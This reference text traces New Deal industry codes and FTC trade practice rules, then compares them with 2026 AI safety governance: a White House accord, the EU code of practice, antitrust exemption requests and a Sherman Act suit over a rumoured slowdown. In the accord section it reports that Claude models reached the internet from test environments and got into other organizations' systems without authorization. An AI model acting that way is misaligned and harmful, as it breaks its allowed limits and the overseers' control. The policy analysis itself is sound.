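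The rules on price and output went much further than anything the Federal Trade Commission had approved. More than 400 codes required firms to file their prices and give notice of changes, so the government now backed the sugar refiners' method. In some industries, a firm that wanted to cut its price had to wait while its competitors tried to dissuade it. The fishing-tackle code banned sales below "reasonable cost", and the steel code banned new blast furnaces. Officials received over 700 applications in the first six weeks and could not review every provision, so the early codes came closest to what the industries wanted.

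In return, industries had to accept labor rules that no conference had required. Every code had to recognize employees' right to organize and bargain through representatives of their own choosing, and employers had to observe minimum wages and maximum hours. Roosevelt's advisers believed higher wages would revive demand by giving workers more to spend.

Drafting took time, and only four industries had approved codes within six weeks. In July 1933 the administration therefore asked individual firms to sign a temporary agreement. Neumann and Taylor write in *The Effect of Institutional Regime Change Within the New Deal* that signers generally promised to pay at least 40 cents an hour and to limit most employees to 35 hours a week. The average wage rose from 35 cents an hour in June 1933 to 43 cents a year later.

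### The Blue Eagle and the collapse of compliance

Johnson disliked litigation and relied mainly on an emblem, the Blue Eagle, which complying firms could display in their windows and advertisements. The administration urged consumers to buy only where they saw it, and Johnson predicted that losing it would be "a sentence of economic death". If a firm broke its code and refused to reform, the NRA could order it to hand in its emblems at the local post office.

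Taylor and Klein model a firm as weighing its expected gain from cheating against its expected loss. Suppose that breaking the code would bring a shop $60 in extra profit on sales and save it $40 in wages. Losing the Blue Eagle would cost it $300 in business, and a conviction would cost it $500. An owner who expects a 30 percent chance of losing the emblem and a 10 percent chance of conviction stands to lose $140 on average, more than the $100 he would gain, so he complies. If he comes to think the chances are 5 percent and 1 percent, his expected loss falls to $20 and he cheats, even though the penalties in the statute have not changed.

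Something like this seems to have happened between late 1933 and the spring of 1934. The NRA's compliance division had about 1,400 employees, more than four times the Federal Trade Commission's entire staff in 1924. Its offices processed 155,102 complaints, but only 564 cases, about one in 275, reached the courts. The NRA's lawyers hesitated to sue because they feared a judge might find the Act unconstitutional.

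Mason recalled that the lumber code worked well for months because firms feared prosecution, but that violators then grew "more brazen and outspoken" and encouraged their neighbors. In December 1933 the volunteer compliance board in Lincoln, Nebraska, resigned in protest at Washington's inaction. It estimated that only 30 percent of the city's firms were complying, though almost all displayed the Blue Eagle.

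Taylor and Klein measured the emblem's importance by checking 200 newspaper advertisements a week. As many as 44 percent carried it in the fall of 1933, about 22 percent in January 1934 and about 5 percent in 1935. There tended to be more complaints about trade practices when fewer advertisements carried the emblem. The emblem's decline may have encouraged cheating, but Taylor and Klein acknowledge that they cannot rule out that cheating discredited the emblem.

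Taylor and Klein describe prison as a possible penalty for breaking a code, but the Act provided only a fine for that offense. It reserved prison for other offenses, such as breaking the president's regulations or operating without a required license, though some owners may have feared prison for breaking a code anyway.

### What the codes did to prices and output

Taylor and Klein used monthly figures for 66 industries from 1927 to 1937, controlling for changes in the money supply, government spending and other factors. Output growth was about 0.6 percentage points a month lower while an industry had a code in force. The estimated effect depended heavily on the share of advertisements that carried the Blue Eagle emblem. Codes were associated with output growth more than 4 points a month lower when the share was 44 percent, and with slightly higher growth when it was 5 percent. This pattern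 is consistent with a cartel that worked for a few months and then broke down. In *The Output Effects of Government Sponsored Cartels During the New Deal*, Taylor (2002) also found that the codes reduced manufacturing output.

Studies of single industries can test for collusion more directly. *Cementing the case for collusion under the National Recovery Administration* (Chicu, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2013) uses records from individual cement plants for four years between 1929 and 1935. When plants compete, a plant can charge more if its neighbor has high costs. Prices followed this pattern before the Act but not under it, which suggests that the plants had stopped competing on price.

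The evidence from macaroni makers is more mixed. *Did the National Industrial Recovery Act Foster Collusion?* (2014) found no change in the gap between their prices and costs. But prices varied less between plants, responded less to changes in cost and stayed the same for longer, all signs of collusion. The macaroni makers may have coordinated their prices without raising their margins. They also had trouble with enforcement, and the head of their code complained in January 1935 that members had come to believe it could not be enforced.

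Taylor and Klein also cite Matthew Krepps, who found that price-cost margins rose more in industries whose codes required open price filing. That makes sense, because open prices discourage price cuts even without federal prosecutions.

Hausman (2021) concludes in *Planning on the Potomac* that some industries, but far from all, used their codes to raise prices and restrict output, and that the Act's effects peaked in the fall of 1933 and the winter of 1934. Louis Galambos, reviewing a later book by Taylor in *Book Reviews* (2019), reports that Taylor found little evidence that the code authorities could sustain agreements that significantly cut output and raised prices.

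Economists disagree more sharply about whether the Act prolonged the Depression. Cole and Ohanian compare bituminous coal, which had a code, with anthracite, whose companies and miners failed to agree on one. Between 1933 and 1934 real wages, measured against their long-term trend, rose 22 percent in bituminous mining and fell 7 percent in anthracite. From April 1933 to May 1935 the price of bituminous coal rose 19 percent relative to consumer services, and the price of anthracite fell 12 percent. But anthracite was also losing household customers to oil and gas, so the missing code may not explain all of the difference.

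Some of their other price evidence is weaker. Textile prices in their table rose by nearly a third between February and April 1933, two months before Roosevelt signed the Act. The government was taking the dollar off gold that spring, which would have raised many prices even without the codes.

Cole and Ohanian then built a model of an economy in which some industries could collude if they agreed to pay high wages. In the model, such policies account for about 60 percent of the gap between actual output and its trend in the later 1930s. This estimate covers the codes, which lasted less than two years, together with the labor law and lax antitrust enforcement that followed them.

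A Levy Institute brief rejects their conclusion and argues that public spending and jobs programs had a much greater effect on growth. Gauti Eggertsson goes further and argues that the Act helped. Prices were falling in 1933 and interest rates were near zero, so anyone who expected the codes to raise prices had a reason to spend sooner.

Neumann and Taylor studied 11 industries through six changes of policy and concluded that the Act slowed a recovery that had already begun. Manufacturing output was 6 percent lower in June 1935, just after the codes ended, than in June 1933, and then rose 41 percent in less than two years. The timing suggests that the codes held back output, but fiscal and monetary policy were also expansionary after 1935. The evidence that codes raised wages and restrained output in some industries is much stronger than the evidence about how long they prolonged the Depression.

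### The Schechter decision

The Schechter brothers ran kosher poultry slaughterhouses in Brooklyn. A jury convicted them of breaking New York's live poultry code. Their offenses included ignoring its wage and hour rules, letting customers pick out individual chickens and selling a chicken unfit to eat. According to March, the trade covered by the code had also held one of the Federal Trade Commission's conferences.

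On May 27, 1935, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the convictions in *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*. The government had argued that industries knew their own problems best. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes replied that Congress could not delegate its lawmaking power to trade associations merely because they were familiar with their business. He called such a delegation "unknown to our law".

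The president's approval did not solve the problem, because Congress had given him almost no standard to apply. Congress had not defined "fair competition", so a code could include nearly anything that he and the industry thought would help. Hughes contrasted this with the Federal Trade Commission Act. That act's phrase "unfair methods of competition" was also vague, but the Commission had to bring a complaint, hear evidence and make findings that a court could review. The recovery codes set rules for a whole industry in advance, without any of these steps.

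Justice Benjamin Cardozo agreed that the Act gave the president "a roving commission" to correct whatever he thought was wrong. Cardozo would have accepted codes that only identified and banned an industry's unfair practices, but he objected to codes that also planned the industry's affairs.

The Court also held that Congress had exceeded its power over interstate commerce. Most of the chickens came from other states, but the Schechters slaughtered and sold them locally, and their employees' wages affected interstate trade only indirectly. The Court later took a much broader view of that power, but the objection to letting private groups make law did not depend on the earlier, narrower view.

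The ruling did not threaten the older conferences, whose rules added nothing to the law. It did not end cooperation on prices either. Between June 1935 and May 1936, the Interior Department received identical bids from steel companies 257 times, yet the Attorney General announced he would not prosecute. Cole and Ohanian connect this leniency to the industry's high wages.

### Oil companies and official acquiescence

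The petroleum industry, which also had a recovery code, had a problem with "distress" gasoline, which small refiners without enough storage had to sell quickly for whatever they could get. These sales pulled down the spot price, the price for immediate delivery. Early in 1935 several major oil companies agreed that each would choose one or more of these refiners, which they called "dancing partners", and buy their surplus.

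The companies could profit even if they did not need the gasoline, because many of their own contracts with wholesalers followed the spot price. Overpaying by a cent a gallon for 10 million gallons would cost them $100,000. If this raised the spot price by half a cent and they sold 100 million gallons at prices tied to it, they would take in another $500,000 without ever having to agree on a price.

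The buying continued after the *Schechter* decision, and the Justice Department prosecuted the companies. They argued that they had only removed an abuse from the market, and that federal officials had known of the program and gone along with it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions 5–2.

Justice William O. Douglas wrote that officials might have "winked at" the program or "tacitly approved" it, but that this gave the companies no immunity. Congress had specified how to obtain an exemption, and the companies had not obtained one for this program. Even formal approval would have lapsed with the Act in June 1935. Douglas also applied the per se rule, under which any combination formed to raise or stabilize prices was illegal, even if the resulting prices were reasonable or the competition it replaced had been destructive.

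In the 1930 film case, the Court did not discuss the Federal Trade Commission's approval. *Socony-Vacuum* later made clear that an official's encouragement could not replace an exemption from Congress. This was harsh on managers who had worked with the government in good faith. But if an official's silence could legalize price fixing, companies would need only one sympathetic official, and buyers would never have a say.

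Antitrust enforcement was reviving by then. Roosevelt had put Thurman Arnold in charge of it, and the Justice Department's new cases rose from 57 in 1935–39 to 223 in 1940–44.

### The return and decline of the conferences

The Federal Trade Commission did not entirely stop holding its conferences while the recovery codes were in force. March opened one for wholesale druggists in December 1934 and told them that experience had shown fixing fair prices to be "not only dangerous but virtually impossible".

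After *Schechter*, Congress extended parts of the Act until April 1936 to allow voluntary agreements. In September 1935 Roosevelt let the Federal Trade Commission approve the agreements' trade practice provisions but kept control of their labor provisions. An industry could therefore choose a voluntary agreement, which had to cover labor, or an ordinary conference, which did not. The antitrust exemption for voluntary agreements covered only trade practices that were already lawful, so it was nearly useless to an industry that wanted to control prices.

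The conferences outlasted this arrangement. The Commission told the Temporary National Economic Committee that by 1940 it had rules for products as varied as tuna, umbrellas and baby chicks. The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, which tightened the law on price discrimination, gave the Commission more material for its Group I rules.

In 1962 the Commission introduced two procedures that served much of the conferences' purpose. One was the "trade regulation rule". MacIntyre and Volhard explain that the Commission investigated a practice, held a public hearing and then issued a rule for everyone concerned. One such rule declared it unfair to call a flashlight battery "leakproof", because nobody had yet made a leakproof one. In a later case, the Commission could rely on the rule instead of proving the point again, as long as the firm had a fair chance to argue that the rule did not apply. These rules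 therefore had more force than Group I rules, and they did not depend on an industry's vote.

The second procedure, the advisory opinion, let a firm ask whether a plan was lawful before carrying it out. Businesses had wanted this since 1914, but MacIntyre, a commissioner, doubted that the opinions were worth the staff's time. The Commission had issued 33 opinions on one kind of promotional plan, and as far as it knew, only one of those plans had gone into effect.

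The conference program faded as the Commission turned to these procedures and to guides it wrote itself. In later decades it withdrew many of the old industry rules and reissued some as guides, including the jewelry trade's rules on describing gold, silver and gems.

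## Government-backed safety codes for AI developers

In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission was again involved in an industry's voluntary rules. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, became a vice chair of the White House task force on artificial intelligence, which is following up on a safety accord that six companies signed in September. The European Union also sponsors a code for AI developers, but a statute with heavy fines backs it. Both the accord and the code cover hazards to the public, which the Commission's conferences in the 1920s mostly did not address.

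### The White House accord

President Trump and the companies' executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, using the name that federal agencies must now use for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, in whose place the White House now lists SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable AI systems:

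1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
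4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Recent incidents prompted the words about hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without authorization. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents.

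The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signers agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei's description seems closer to the text, since the companies promised to set up controls without settling what the controls had to achieve.

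The task force has no rules to enforce either. It must report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibility (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The 120 days began when it adopted its charter on October 15, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026), so the report should be due in mid-February 2027. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

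That first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But the task force's leaders had warned companies that week that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. One of the leaders, Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to report breaches and hacks. The accord gave the leaders no penalties to impose, so it is unclear what they could do to a company that reported late.

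On December 3 the task force met the six companies and agreed on the first dates, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
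| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Most of these are easy to verify, and a company that missed one would look bad. But they are mostly about setting up an organization. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, agree that the work will begin in the summer, and still meet its deadline. The companies also promised only to "aim" for the board meeting, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

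### The accord and Group II rules

In the 1920s the accord would have belonged in Group II, among the rules that the Federal Trade Commission accepted as an industry's view of good practice and did not enforce. A company that never hires an auditor breaks no law by that alone. It might break one by telling customers that it had an auditor when it did not, since section 5 now covers deceptive practices. (The parallels with the 1920s, here and below, are this reference's own. The arguments about AI and antitrust belong to the authors named with them.)

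The accord is vaguer than most Group II rules. An edible-oil packer knew exactly what it meant to put its name and address on the container. An AI company has to decide for itself what counts as an adequate control, at least until the minimum standards are due, and even those will be "internal". Fewer companies also took part. The Commission invited a whole industry to its conferences, but the accord's six signers don't include Microsoft or Amazon, which both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body.

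The accord is stronger than the Group II rules in one respect, because it provides for auditors and board committees. The Group II rules came with neither, and the Commission seldom checked whether anyone followed them. The AI companies will need the extra checking because safety controls cost money, as does delaying a product to fix what an auditor has found, whereas many Group II rules saved firms money, such as the limit on free samples of shirting.

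### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's code works differently because the duties come from a statute. The AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, and puts extra duties on the providers of those that pose a "systemic risk". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites Article 55's duties to evaluate models, reduce their risks and report on them as a way to raise minimum safety standards. Independent experts drafted the code of practice with contributions from companies, researchers and civil society groups, and the European Commission published it in July 2025.

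Signing the code is voluntary, but a company must obey the Act whether or not it signs. Under Article 55, a provider may rely on the code to show that it is meeting its duties until the EU has formal technical standards. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Meta, for example, declined to sign in 2025 but is still subject to the Act.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaking the Act, whether deliberately or through negligence. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million. When it sets a fine, the Commission must take into account the company's commitments under the code.

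This makes the code more like the Group I rules, which the Federal Trade Commission enforced because it believed they restated existing law. In both cases the offense is breaking the statute, and the rules or code help a firm see what it requires.

But signing a Group I rule made little legal difference, while signing the European code gives a company a recognized way to prove that it complies. The Act also spells out new duties specific to AI, whereas Group I rules added nothing to the law. And an AI company can be fined for its first violation, not just ordered to stop.

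### The request for an antitrust exemption

Neither code requires anyone to develop AI more slowly. Some of the companies have said they might want to slow down, and want the others to join them. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) starts from an Anthropic Institute essay about AI systems that could design their own successors. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. Anthropic thought stopping alone would only change which company was ahead.

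On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin.

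AI companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This went well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay, since a waiver for conversations would not obviously cover an agreement to hold back products. Congress already had a smaller proposal before it, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. In July, Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill that would exempt AI companies when they share information about threats.

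The administration was hostile. "Moat-digging" meant that the companies were using safety to protect themselves from competitors. Trump had already called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity because they were asking for more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

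Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but a company can consistently ask for both. If it fears losing ground by slowing down alone, it could sensibly want either a law that binds its rivals or permission to make a deal with them. A company that wanted less competition could ask for the same two things, so the request is weak evidence of motive. The same was true of the trade associations that wanted advance approval for their plans in the 1920s.

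### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a California federal court on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies broke the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve competing products more slowly, and that this makes subscriptions worth less. They seek an injunction and damages of three times what the subscribers lost.

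The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, as Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also cite OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The complaint includes no internal emails or meeting minutes.

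The plaintiffs argue that requesting a waiver shows the companies knew their conduct was risky, and that going ahead without one shows intent. The sugar refiners had also taken their plan to the government first, and this did not protect them. A company considering a safety agreement might conclude that it is better off not consulting officials, which would be bad for anyone who wants such agreements made openly.

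The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies lobbying for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies controlled safety. The two sides agree to a surprising extent about the danger, but disagree about whether competitors may address it through a private agreement.

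The weak point of the plaintiffs' case seems to be proving that the companies agreed to slow down. Publicly praising a rival's idea is different from promising to carry it out, and weeks of joint work might have produced only a shared test or a common way of reporting accidents. The plaintiffs also have to show that a slowdown harmed them, which will be hard if the companies keep releasing better models. But the companies cannot safely use White House support as a defense. The accord encourages its signers to meet and set standards, and under the *Socony-Vacuum* decision an official's encouragement does not replace an exemption from Congress.

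### Safety as a defense

If the companies agreed to slow down, they would presumably argue that this made the public safer. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from bidding against each other on price. It argued that competitive bidding would lower the quality of engineering and endanger public health and safety. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

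Congress had already chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act, so the Court did not have to decide whether cheap engineering produces dangerous buildings. An industry could not avoid the Act by arguing that competition was bad for its customers. Felstead thinks courts are also unlikely to accept the argument that competition in AI is too dangerous.

Developers who paused work on a dangerous model would be restricting the hazard itself, whereas the engineers restricted bidding, which was linked to safety only indirectly, because a low bidder might skimp on the design. Felstead allows that a court might be more sympathetic to such a pause, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But a pause is a more obvious restraint than a ban on bidding, because it keeps a product off the market. Courts normally apply the per se rule to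 agreements between competitors to limit output, condemning them without hearing the justification.

Many kinds of safety cooperation would not come close to this line. Suppose four developers design a common test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and each decides for itself what to do with a model that fails. A court would probably treat this as an agreement on a standard and weigh its effects. If the developers also agree not to release new models for six months, they are limiting output, which is much harder to defend even though it might prevent more harm.

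### Felstead's case for a narrow mechanism

Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, believes that fear of antitrust suits discourages even cooperation that would probably be legal. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) gives the example of a joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. The companies tested only models they had already released, although a test is clearly more useful before release. This was possibly because sharing unreleased models would have attracted regulators' attention, but that is a guess, and a company has other reasons to hide an unfinished product from a rival.

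A pause raises the problem in its most acute form. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly they commit themselves:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk.
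- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with each other, a court might condemn it outright.

The features that would make a pause work are also evidence of an illegal agreement. Companies would need to make commitments, notify and check on one another, and penalize any that cheated. The film distributors' arbitration system had the same problem, since it depended on joint enforcement, which made it illegal.

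Felstead proposes changing two existing statutes. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss. If a joint project cost customers $100 million, its members would owe them $100 million instead of $300 million. But the law excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead proposes that Congress allow those with a demonstrable link to reducing a risk, through a process that is transparent, time-limited and open to review. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust liability for sharing information about cyber threats. Congress could add a similar exemption for sharing information about the risks of frontier models.

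Felstead's first proposal resembles Commissioner Nelson Gaskill's plan for advance approval in the 1920s but is much narrower. Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI companies and wants conditions that keep the mechanism from becoming "cover for ordinary collusion". The hard part would be deciding whether a particular pause reduces a risk, and a company that had fallen behind would have good reason to find a risk that justified pausing.

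He also notes that a statute requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. He considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

### Opposition to an exemption and support for guidance

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They propose a way to structure safety talks between the companies until Washington has what they consider real leadership. Their position therefore allows a good deal of cooperation on safety, as long as the companies remain subject to antitrust law.

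In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), law professor Zephyr Teachout notes that AI companies have asked for immunity from collusion laws, a special regulator for AI alone, and a federal law overriding state laws, while warning that their own products could cause mass destruction. All of these requests would free them from rules that other businesses have to follow. This objection is stronger than a general suspicion of big companies because the requests would remove several checks at once. It applies less well to Felstead's proposals, which would leave state safety laws in place.

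The most common view among antitrust specialists may be that existing law is adequate if officials explain it better. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) published anonymous answers from a panel of experts that includes former senior enforcers. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One panelist warned of "a long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought an ordinary standard-setting organization might be enough, and a third wanted the government to regulate AI directly, arguing that the developers had shown they lacked the incentive to prevent the risks.

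One panelist cited *Professional Engineers* as a reason for officials to be careful even in their guidance. If officials accept that safety can outweigh a loss of competition, they may have to consider every other social goal an industry puts forward. The panelist still preferred guidance to a statute because guidance is easier to change or withdraw. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel, yet the panel showed less support for an exemption than might have been expected.

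The agencies now offer less general guidance than they once did. Their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors described "safety zones" for agreements unlikely to do harm. The Commission and the Justice Department withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, and Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented. In 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines. By July they were working on an update, and several experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) wanted the safety zones back. Ferguson's dissent suggests he might favor guidance for companies that cooperate, even though he distrusts the AI companies' request for an exemption.

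A company can also ask the government about a specific proposed plan. The Justice Department gives its view in a business review letter, and the Federal Trade Commission can do so in an advisory opinion. These are the modern, formal version of what William Donovan did when he reviewed associations' plans in the 1920s. They would suit a joint testing program well, because the companies could describe exactly what they meant to share.

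But a letter gives a company limited protection. The Justice Department can change its position, as Donovan had warned the sugar refiners, and its letter does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. A favorable letter would not have prevented the *Buist* plaintiffs from suing. Felstead also considers the procedure more burdensome than general guidance, and one of the Chamber's panelists stressed that the agencies would have to reply promptly.

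### How far the comparison with the 1920s holds

In its number of firms, AI is most like sugar refining, where a few companies produced most of the output. Six companies signed the accord, and four of them are defendants in *Buist*. An inspector could visit all six several times a year, which nobody could have done with the hundreds of manufacturers that accepted the furniture rules. Having so few companies makes the accord easier to police than most of the old codes, but it also makes it easier for them to restrain competition, so an agreement to slow down is more dangerous to customers. Unlike sugar, AI models differ from one another and improve quickly. A company might be able to tell when a rival has cut its price, but not how fast the rival is developing its next model.

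Felstead observes that the harm from unsafe AI would fall largely on outsiders. In that respect, the accord is closer to the case of leaded gasoline than to that of paving bricks. An AI company that spends an extra month testing a model bears the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the signing that "safety is how trust is earned", and customers may well pay more for a model that does not leak their data, but they have less reason to pay more for one that does not hack other people. A catastrophe would hurt AI companies too, which gives them a reason for caution that the gasoline companies lacked, but each would bear only a small share of the damage.

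Checking compliance is easy for some parts of the accord and very hard for others. Anyone can find out whether a company has hired an auditor, as anyone could count the sizes in a brick maker's catalog. Learning whether a model's controls work takes access and expertise. Felstead expects that a pause would also be technically difficult to verify, and that companies would have a huge incentive to cheat. The Ethyl corporation's own medical director led much of the research on leaded gasoline, which suggests paying attention to who employs the checkers. Under the accord, each company hires its auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's own board. Michael's reporting system could give the government a second source of information, if companies use it.

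AI is also changing much faster than the technology in most of the industries that had codes in the 1920s. Felstead cites the evaluation group METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles about every four months. At that rate, the length would grow eightfold in a year, the usual interval between revisions of the brick makers' list. It would double between the signing of the accord in September and the January deadline for minimum standards. The limit on lead in gasoline, by contrast, lasted more than thirty years.

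This supports Hoover's argument that statutes cannot keep up with industry and that voluntary standards can adjust, but only if the companies revise their standards that quickly. Six competitors may struggle to agree on changes every few months. A statute could also leave the technical details to an agency, as the AI Act partly does by relying on a code. Anthropic concedes that the growth might level off.

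The comparison is weakest on foreign competition. The trade practice codes dealt mainly with competition inside the United States, so a firm that obeyed them usually worried about a competitor in another state. Anthropic thinks a useful pause would need leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and warns that a slowdown that let the least cautious catch up could leave everyone less safe. The Trump administration wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, which makes it less likely to support a pause. Radio is a better precedent here than any trade code because its interference crossed state borders. Congress could address that with a national law, but no legislature can pass a law that binds every country.

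Foreign competition is a weaker argument against the measures in the accord. Hiring an auditor and checking that a model cannot break into other systems may delay a product a little, but a company can do both while its rivals abroad keep working. The EU's AI Act also covers some of those rivals, because it applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A Chinese developer that offers a model there has the same duties as Anthropic, though one that sells only in China does not.
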